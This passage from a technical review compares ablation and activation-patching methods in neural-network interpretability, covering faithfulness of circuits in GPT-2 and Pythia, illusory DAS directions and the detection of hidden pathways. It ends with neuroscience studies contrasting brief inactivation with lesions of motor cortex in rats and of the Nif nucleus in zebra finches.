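A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, which can happen when the ablation disables components that favour the wrong one. If circuits are ranked by how close their scores are to 1, switching from mean ablation to resampling moves the hand-found circuit from second to last and Edge Pruning from last to first.

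Part of this is because each circuit has an advantage under the ablation used to develop it. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to test their circuit, while Zhang and colleagues used resampling scores to choose the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits. Still, which circuit seems to describe the model best depends on which column of the table you read.

### Does another replacement value explain the model's errors?

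Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its successes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test sentences. Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand chose the same wrong name in only 15.2 percent of these. The figure was 10.0 percent under optimal ablation and 40.6 percent under resampling. Resampling also gave the highest figure for the other three circuits.

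Resampling seems to have recovered more of the model's errors mainly because it made the circuits err more often. On sentences that the full model got right, the hand-found circuit agreed with it 99.5 percent of the time under mean ablation and 91.2 percent under resampling. The circuit chooses between only two names, so if it errs more often, it will reproduce more of the model's errors by accident. The percentages imply that when the circuit chose the wrong name, the model had made the same mistake only about 4 percent of the time under resampling, compared with about a fifth of the time under mean ablation.

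The results were similar for a small four-layer model completing Python documentation. Resampling raised the share of errors reproduced by the circuit found by hand from 35.8 to 38.9 percent, but agreement on right answers fell from 77.1 to 47.2 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried taking replacement values from sentences that the model gets wrong. This reproduced more errors on the indirect object task, but adding a constant bias towards the repeated name worked at least as well. Apparently the new values made the circuit favour the wrong name in general, which doesn't explain why the model fails on particular sentences.

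Adding missing parts to the hand-found circuit worked much better. A search guided by the model's errors added 63 combinations of head and token position. On a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, which included 225 errors, the share of errors the circuit reproduced under mean ablation rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. A constant push that reduced agreement on right answers by the same amount reproduced only 20.4 percent of the errors. The additions also helped under resampling, where the share of errors reproduced rose from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and agreement on right answers rose from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. Because the search used mean ablation and not resampling, this improvement is fairly strong evidence that the original circuit was incomplete.

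### When a disagreement may not be one

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use different circuits for rare and common words. They tested five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt listed five words, a target word and ten unrelated words, then repeated the first five, and the model had to predict the target next. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixed control set.

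The researchers ran ACDC three times in each condition to search for circuits. They call their ablation resampling, but it is counterfactual ablation, because the replacement values came from a prompt that differed only in the five repeated words.

Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, which suggested some specialization. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections that all conditions shared, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points larger the gain was on that band than on the others.

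| Model | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under counterfactual ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it nearly disappeared under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as a sign that counterfactual ablation created the advantage.

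The table doesn't support that inference well. Under zero ablation, the three larger models got fewer than one prompt in 200 right, so their accuracy was too low to show much difference. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was two to four times as large as under counterfactual ablation, but it failed the significance test because the results varied more.

A result can be significant under one ablation method and not another without the methods disagreeing, as the researchers point out in the same paper. In a second experiment, on making verbs agree with their subjects, Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage of 1.9 points under counterfactual ablation and a nonsignificant 0.2 points under zero ablation. When the researchers compared the two methods directly, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.22).

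The paper's broader conclusion, that the circuits do much the same thing for all the bands, doesn't depend on this point. Under counterfactual ablation, the added connections raised accuracy by 12 to 76 points on their own band, and 81 to 97 percent of that gain carried over to the others.

The same study shows how much circuits vary when the ablation method stays fixed. In Pythia-1.4B, three searches on fresh prompts from the same band found circuits that shared only 21 to 27 percent of their connections, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used to find the others. If two ablation methods select different connections, their results may therefore differ no more than two runs of one method would. To show that the method matters, researchers would need to repeat the search several times with each method.

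Different ablations can also agree when a network has separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In one of these models, mean-ablating the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 cut copying accuracy from 100 percent to zero and left recall intact. Mean-ablating the MLPs in those layers cut recall to 20 percent and left copying almost intact. In all six models that passed this test of separation, a search with counterfactual ablation found circuits for the two rules that overlapped little, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

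### What makes disagreement grow?

The best-supported pattern is that ablation methods disagree more when a larger share of the network is ablated. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained small add-on weights so that language models could perform a task through as few connections as possible while counterfactual ablation switched off the rest. Some of the resulting circuits had only three connections.

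Mean ablation broke several of these circuits. On Python documentation, a circuit with 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and one with 512 in Llama-3.2-3B both scored zero, while one with 512 in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92 percent. That last circuit contained 5.7 percent of its network's connections, compared with 1.8 and 2.5 percent for the two that scored zero.

Three circuits aren't many, and the training might have made them fragile by fitting the models to counterfactual values. But Senthil Kumar found similar fragility in circuits from unmodified models when those circuits left out a comparable share of connections. The circuits from unmodified models that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the network.

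The indirect object results fit this pattern. Across the three methods, faithfulness varied by 0.08 for the circuit with 6,498 connections, 0.30 for the one with 402 and 0.52 for the one with about 260. Different searches produced these circuits, so size may not be the only cause. *Through the Looking Glass* also found close agreement when it ablated only the most important components, and wide disagreement when it ablated everything else. This makes sense because each replacement slightly disturbs the input to later components, and thousands of small disturbances can add up.

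It is harder to tell whether finer units cause more disagreement. In the three larger Pythia models, zero ablation left accuracy at 35 to 90 percent when the researchers preserved every outgoing connection of the components in the core. When they preserved only the selected connections, accuracy was at most 0.5 percent. But the finer test also ablated many more connections, so the drop could come from the finer units or from the larger number of connections ablated. The Gemma experiment ablated one head at a time and found a reversal for one feature and agreement for another. A fair test would ablate the same share of a network in coarse and fine units, but none of these studies did that.

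The reference distribution clearly matters. Replacement values from a distribution too unlike the test inputs introduce a lot of false information, which probably explains the heavy damage when Pochinkov and colleagues resampled from random text. If the distribution is too similar to the test inputs, the replacement values may retain the signal the experiment is meant to remove, as may have happened in Gemma.

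### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit has to perform whatever task the ablation leaves it, so the best circuit can depend on the ablation. Two methods that delete different information test different things, so their conflicting results can both be right. Miller and colleagues therefore don't recommend one correct ablation, and ask researchers to state precisely what they claim about a circuit.

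This view accounts well for a large disagreement in the copying experiment. The shared core of Pythia-410M copied the right word 51 percent of the time with counterfactual ablation, but at most 0.5 percent of the time with mean ablation. The two prompts in a counterfactual pair are identical for the first 16 of their 21 words, and a Pythia model processes text from left to right, so its activations at those positions are identical too. Replacing them changes nothing, and information about the target word remains available there throughout the network. Mean ablation replaces them with averages over many prompts, which erases the target word everywhere outside the core, so the core has to carry the word by itself from the start. Counterfactual ablation tests only whether the core can use the repetition to retrieve the word, which is a much easier task.

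The Gemma reversal may have a similar explanation. Zero ablation tests whether the feature depends on anything head 3 supplies, including a constant, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the head's output varies between the test sequences. Both results could be correct, but summarising either one as "head 3 drives the feature" or "head 3 does not drive the feature" would be a mistake.

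The view is harder to reconcile with the results for the indirect object circuit found by hand, which scored 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. Both methods drew on sentences with three different names and deleted all information about the particular input from the ablated heads. They differed only in what they inserted in its place.

Resampling sets a harder task, because the circuit must find the right name while the other heads carry information about different people. The intact model never has to do this, so a circuit could fail at it and still be a good account of how the model normally works. And if we count every change in score as a change of task, no result could show that a replacement value had distorted the experiment.

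Another result from the copying experiment is hard to explain as a change of task. In Pythia-70M, adding the connections specific to one band to the shared core raised accuracy on that band by 12.2 points under counterfactual ablation and 11.5 points under mean ablation, but lowered it by 11.5 points under zero ablation. The added connections carried the model's own activations, so restoring them should have brought the network closer to normal. The likelier explanation is that zeroing the other connections had put the model in a state where its own activations no longer had their usual effect.

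## When does an off-distribution state make the result misleading?

An off-distribution state makes the result misleading when the unusual part of the state changes the output by a route that the network doesn't use on natural inputs. The intervention can then produce exactly the answer the researcher predicted, which makes the error hard to notice. If the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, the experiment can still be valid.

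Most research on this problem concerns activation patching, especially methods that train a direction to patch. In the best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher picks a place in the network and a variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher then uses gradient descent to train a direction so that copying the projection on it from one run into another changes the output as if the variable had changed.

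### How two natural states make an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to show how easily patching leaves the natural region. Suppose that a state consists of two numbers, and that the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One natural state lies at the right-hand edge, $c + (r, 0)$, and another at the top, $c + (0, r)$. A patch that takes the first number from the right-hand state and the second from the top state produces $c + (r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

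$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

Both ingredients are natural, but the mixture lies 41 percent further out than any natural state, because in the disc a large first number never occurs together with a large second one. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex regions free of this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, in which every combination of natural values is natural.

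They also measured the effect in Llama models, using three common interventions: adding the difference between two averages, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and DAS. All three produced states that differed more from natural states than a comparison sample of natural states did.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some of this divergence is harmless. If the rest of the network reads a state $h$ only through a weight matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

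$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and nothing later changes. Divergence can also be harmless when a number affects the output only through its sign. A patch that changes it from 3 to 1 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, yet the output stays the same.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. They illustrate it with a network that reads a state of four numbers and computes three units, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero:

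$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| State | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
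|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but B1 becomes class A only through $u_3$, which no natural state activates. B2 becomes class A through $u_1$, as A1 does. A researcher who looked only at the scores would judge the patches equally successful.

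As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states. The network then no longer classifies it as A, which they take as confirmation that the patch worked only because it left the natural region. But that nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2, and its score is zero. The patch on B2 would therefore also fail this check, even though it worked through a unit that natural A states use.

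Testing a patch in only one context can also miss a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. With the signal at 0.5, the patched B1 is class A, as intended. At 0.9 it becomes class C, although a signal of 0.9 never moves a natural state into class C.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The patch on B1 is good evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer A, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output, but it is poor evidence about how the network normally recognises A. Even a vector with $Wv = 0$ can invalidate a claim about individual weights, because it changes the separate products of weights and activations but not their sum. Grant and colleagues therefore think that nobody can list all the harmless divergences without first specifying the claim.

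### The dispute over illusory directions

The argument about how often this happens began two years earlier. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Here $h_3$ carries the signal. They call $h_1$ disconnected because the output ignores it, and $h_2$ dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The patch adds half the difference in $h_1$ to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what an input of 5 would give, even though the patch didn't change $h_3$.

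They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They trained DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to the task. The table gives the fall in the logit difference when the patch reverses the order of the names. A fall above 100 percent means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

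| Patch | MLP: fall | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: fall | Stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the next weights ignore. Patching the whole MLP activation even helped the model slightly. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. They concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and the residual stream direction was real. They expected illusory directions to be common, because an MLP between two communicating components will usually contain both a disconnected direction that tracks the signal and a dormant one that could affect it.

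Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agreed that the pattern will be common but rejected the word "illusion". Natural inputs vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part. They applied the removal test to $h_3$ in the copying network. With the disconnected part of $h_3$ removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ failed the test even though it is the direction that carries the signal.

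This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the result for $h_3$ is 5 again. But the result for the illusory direction is also 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden state. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the 1.8 for $h_3$. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the illusory direction in the copying network. GPT-2's MLP feeds into 768 dimensions, so the test may still be informative there.

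Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. A second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the directions probably overfitted. Makelov and colleagues respond to the criticism that the effect was small by arguing that a 46.7 percent shift is considerable for one component, and that three such components would change the answer. Their directions for the indirect object task also worked on names and sentence templates that were not used in training.

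Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The conference version adds that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. The hardest result to explain away is that DAS found an even stronger direction after the researchers had replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, since such a direction can't reveal anything the layer learned.

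### When a part does more than the whole

Researchers can settle some of the dispute without agreeing on what counts as an illusion. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of patching each trained direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. If patching a trained direction moves the output by 3 and patching the whole state moves it by 1, then patching the rest of the state must move it by about −2.

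DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, the published DAS scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz searched every layer and sentence region in six small models. At 4,630 places, patching the whole state had no clear effect, alone or together with another region, but DAS found a direction with a clear effect at 4,300 of them. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-state patch instead of making the new answer as likely as possible, most of the excess disappeared, which suggests that the usual training objective causes most of it.

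The comparison takes little compute, but it checks only the size of an effect. In the copying network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole stream, so it would look suspicious.

### Hidden pathways with a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways themselves. They used four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are"). The other was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

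A planted unit measures how far the state lies along some direction at a later layer. It becomes active only if that value exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt in the benchmark and the model's answers are unchanged, but an intervention can set it off. Each modified model received 24 such units, which affected the output in one of four ways:

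- new units wrote to the residual stream directly;
- the units drove one existing neuron outside its usual range;
- they spread the same push over 64 existing neurons;
- they spread it over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination of values was unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. These included full patches, differences between averages, and several forms of DAS. Whenever an intervention produced the right answer, they switched the planted units off and checked whether the answer flipped back. If it did, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

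Because they knew this answer, they could test methods for detecting such cases. They report the AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random wrong-mechanism success higher than a random genuine one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An obvious method is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural states. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states (local PCA). Neither scored above 0.62 in any test. On the pronoun task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both also scored below 0.5 on verb agreement in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. In these cases, the misleading successes lay closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

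Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the answer, while a genuine change of answer often requires a larger shift. This may be partly because their design made the pathways powerful. Distance was somewhat useful across all interventions, successful or not. The nearest-neighbour score's performance at detecting those in which the planted units supplied most of the margin ranged from 0.53 to 0.84. But it didn't help show whether a successful patch worked for the right reason, which is the question that matters for interpretation.

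### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own method looks at what happens after the intervention. It has four steps:

1. Run natural prompts for each answer and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin, $\text{LD}$, the difference between the two answers' logits.
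3. Run the intervention again, but force each of these neurons back into the range recorded for that answer, one layer at a time. Call the new margin $\text{LD}_\Pi$.
4. Divide the margin lost by the typical margin on natural prompts.

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median}\,|\text{LD}|}$$

They call the result Hidden-Pathway Contribution. Suppose the typical natural margin is 4, and a patch produces "she" with a margin of 5. If the margin falls to 1 once the neurons are back in range, the score is $(5 - 1)/4 = 1$. A divergence scores zero if it has no effect on later layers.

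The table compares this score with local-PCA distance. "Visible" pathways are the three kinds in which single units leave their range. For the last column, Liu and Chen first moved each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted through similar natural activations, then limited the neurons' ranges.

| Model and task | Distance, all pathways | HPC, visible | HPC, in range | HPC with projection, in range |
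|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
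| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways are less impressive than they seem. When the pathway consists of new units that are always silent on natural prompts, forcing them back into range switches them off, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They treat these cases as a sanity check. The real test is the in-range pathways, where the basic method fails everywhere except on verb agreement in GPT-2. Projection helps in the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but no version works reliably on the pronoun task in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5-7B.

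The benchmark also showed that trained searches tend to find hidden pathways. When DAS was trained on a model with visible pathways, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task. For verb agreement, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. If an easier route exists, a high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism.

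### What turned up in unmodified models

Because planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, Liu and Chen also ran the test on the original models. They counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patches and DAS, the share of these was at most 0.8 percent in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

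They then ran a restricted search, in which DAS could not use the direction it would normally find or the directions along which natural states vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of those high-variance directions excluded, the search succeeded 2,232 times, and no success scored above 1. The genuine signal apparently extends beyond the excluded directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30 percent of the successes on verb agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). On pronouns the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and the indirect object task had none. All the high scores came from patches at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. Forcing neurons into range can also trigger self-repair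 in later layers, which distorts the score.

The low rate for ordinary patches is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push single units out of their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single units left their range, but at most 2.6 percent when every unit stayed within it. The method also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a route through attention, which may be important. At the places where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an effect for DAS but none for the whole state, freezing the later attention patterns removed 75 percent of the total DAS effect. Most of those effects were small, so they don't contradict Liu and Chen's low rate for patches that change the answer.

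### Keeping interventions near natural states

A researcher can try to prevent bad interventions instead of detecting them afterwards. Grant and colleagues train DAS with a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. For each patched state, they average natural states that have the properties the patch is supposed to produce, such as a plural subject, and penalise the patched state's distance from that average.

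In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. In a small artificial network, a version of the penalty cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and success was above 99 percent with or without it. Directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes that were absent from training. Over 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variation in how well the directions worked on those classes.

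Grant and colleagues acknowledge that staying closer to natural states doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. The target is also an average, and an average of natural states can behave unlike any of them, as in the four-number network.

In GPT-2 tests, Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in the later layers. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, DAS had relied mainly on planted units in 98.5 to 100 percent of its successes. With the penalty, that share fell below 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The search found the natural mechanism once the penalty discouraged the shortcut. The restricted search can't use the natural direction. With the penalty, it succeeded less often, and at least 92 percent of its remaining successes still depended mainly on planted units.

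In another approach, Grace Luo and colleagues train a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on a language model's activations, then use it to move altered activations back towards natural ones. Liu and Chen describe this approach but didn't test it. The correction should make the state at the intervention site look more natural, but the misleading successes on the benchmark often looked natural there already, so it wouldn't necessarily remove them.

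### What carries over to ablation

These rates don't transfer directly to zero or mean ablation. The studies count patches that produced a predicted answer, and DAS searches for directions that produce it. Zero and mean ablation involve no such search, and researchers usually measure how far performance falls. In that measurement, a hidden pathway would tend to exaggerate or conceal damage. Optimal ablation is closer to DAS because it fits its constant to the network's performance, but none of these studies tested it.

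Any of these methods can cause spoofing, as the four-number network shows. Its unit $u_3$ stays inactive on every natural input. The third number is 1 in all four natural states, so it carries no information. Setting it to zero activates $u_3$ and raises the score of A1 from 0.25 to 1.25, while mean ablation leaves it at 1 and changes nothing. But mean ablation of the first number, whose average is 0.25, activates $u_3$ in A2 and raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75. Resampling A2's first number from A1 also activates $u_3$ and raises the score to 2.

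## What happened when the same brain areas were silenced briefly and then destroyed?

Neuroscientists can silence a brain area briefly or destroy it permanently. If each method removed only what the area contributes to a skill, both should impair the skill equally. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on one area in rats and another in songbirds. In both species, silencing the area badly disrupted a learned skill, but animals whose area had been destroyed performed the skill well when they next had the chance, some days later. In the birds, the researchers traced the disruption to a second area, which stopped working properly when it suddenly lost its input from the first.

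An acute inactivation silences an area for seconds to hours. A chronic lesion destroys it permanently, and researchers test the animal after it has had time to recover. Acute inactivation almost always impairs behaviour more, and on the usual explanation it is the better guide to what the area does. A lesioned animal has days or weeks to find another way of doing the task, so a mild deficit may understate the area's role. In *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, a philosopher's case study of this experiment, Sullivan (2016) quotes a neuroscientist's claim that inactivating neurons can prove that they are necessary for a behaviour.

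Otchy and colleagues considered another explanation. Brain areas are densely connected, and each works properly only within a limited range of conditions. Suddenly cutting off one area's signals might disrupt even the computations that the receiving areas normally do on their own. If those areas later adjusted to the loss, the skill would return. The mild effect of the lesion would then be a better guide to the silenced area's role than the effect of brief silencing.

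### Why the animals could not be allowed to practise

Both explanations predict that a lesioned animal will improve. If the animal has to find a new way to do the task, it needs practice, but if a brain area only has to readjust to a missing input, the animal could recover without practice.

Practice is hard to rule out for basic abilities such as vision and reaching, because an animal with brain damage still uses its eyes and limbs all day, whether or not anyone trains it. Otchy and colleagues therefore chose two skills that animals use only in particular situations: a timed sequence of lever presses in rats and the courtship song of zebra finches. A rat, for example, can't practise the lever presses when it has no lever.

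Each rat also settles on its own precise paw movements, and each finch has its own song. An animal that relearned the skill might develop a different version, so the return of the old version suggests that the original memory survived.

### The rats and the lever

The lever task came from *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015). A thirsty rat received water for pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The motor cortex is a region involved in controlling movement. Rats that lost it before training never learned the sequence, but rats that lost it after training performed the sequence as well as they had before the loss.

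Otchy and colleagues trained five rats until their performance levelled off, then injected muscimol into the part of motor cortex that controls the preferred forepaw. Muscimol acts on the same receptors as one of the brain's inhibitory chemicals and silences nearby neurons until it wears off. The test began 90 minutes after the injection and lasted only ten minutes, to give the rats little time to find another way to do the task. On alternate days the rats received salt water instead.

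A trial counted as a success if the interval was within 20 percent of the target, which meant 560 to 840 milliseconds for most of the rats. Muscimol sharply reduced the share of successes and disturbed the paw movements, while salt water made no detectable difference. Two of the rats, when given larger doses, made only a few single presses and earned no water.

The drug did more harm than the lesions, but probably not because it reached more tissue. The lesions were larger than 23 cubic millimetres. Earlier studies had injected ten times as much fluid, though at a lower concentration, and found that the drug affected 4 to 14 cubic millimetres.

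One rat went through both procedures. At the standard dose of the drug it nearly stopped succeeding, and its performance still suffered when the researchers gave it a weaker solution. They later destroyed its motor cortex, and ten days after that, in its first session back at the lever, it performed as it had before the lesion. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the comparison began by accident when Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, damaged a rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to destroy the area completely to see what would happen.

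The one rat that had both procedures is informative because it made its old paw movements in the first session, before it could have relearned them. The other lesioned rats came from the study by Kawai and colleagues, who first tested them 5 to 10 days after surgery. The success rate that Otchy and colleagues plot for those rats includes sessions from the second week of renewed training, when they had already practised again.

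### Adding activity instead of removing it

The researchers also disrupted motor cortex with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons. They used a virus to give neurons in five other rats the gene for a protein that makes them fire in response to light, then fixed a small red lamp over the area. In about 30 percent of trials, the first lever press switched on the lamp.

A one-second pulse of light reduced the success rate across the five rats as a group, and a 50-millisecond pulse reduced it in the three rats that received it. The longer pulse reduced it more. Neither pulse caused visible movements in resting rats, so the light probably didn't disrupt the task just by jerking the paw.

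The short flash lasted only a fourteenth of the interval the rat had to time and removed no motor cortex, yet it disrupted a skill that rats can perform without that region of motor cortex. An unusual signal from a brain area can evidently do more harm than losing the area.

Otchy and colleagues couldn't say where the harm occurred. Motor cortex sends signals to many deeper structures, including the basal ganglia, the brainstem and the spinal cord, and nobody had mapped the circuit that produces the lever skill. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) later studied a similar skill and two sets of neurons that send signals to the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia. In trained rats, silencing the neurons in motor cortex had no effect, but silencing those in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, made the rats lose the skill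 and kept them from relearning it. The skill therefore seems to depend on the route from thalamus to striatum, but this doesn't explain how the muscimol or the light disrupted it.

### The finches and their song

The song circuit of zebra finches is much better known. A male learns his song when young and repeats it nearly unchanged for life. A cluster of neurons called HVC is essential for the learned song and probably generates its timing. A smaller cluster, Nif, receives information about sound and sends HVC signals that make its neurons more likely to fire. *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* summarises earlier evidence that silencing Nif disrupts song learning in young birds, while destroying it has little effect on the song of adults.

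Otchy and colleagues first confirmed the result in adults by destroying Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, using a toxin that kills neurons. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were close to the originals. The researchers measured how long each syllable lasted and how noisy it was, then calculated how far the whole distribution of syllables had shifted. They found no significant shift on the second, third or seventh day.

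In five other birds, they injected muscimol into Nif on both sides. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their song had lost its structure. It resembled subsong, the variable sounds of a very young finch, which Auditory Neuroscience's *Song learning in birds* compares to a baby's babbling. Young birds produce subsong without HVC, and adults return to something like it after losing HVC. The birds' syllable durations had about the same spread as those of birds without HVC. This suggested that silencing Nif had in effect disabled HVC, though with only five birds in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

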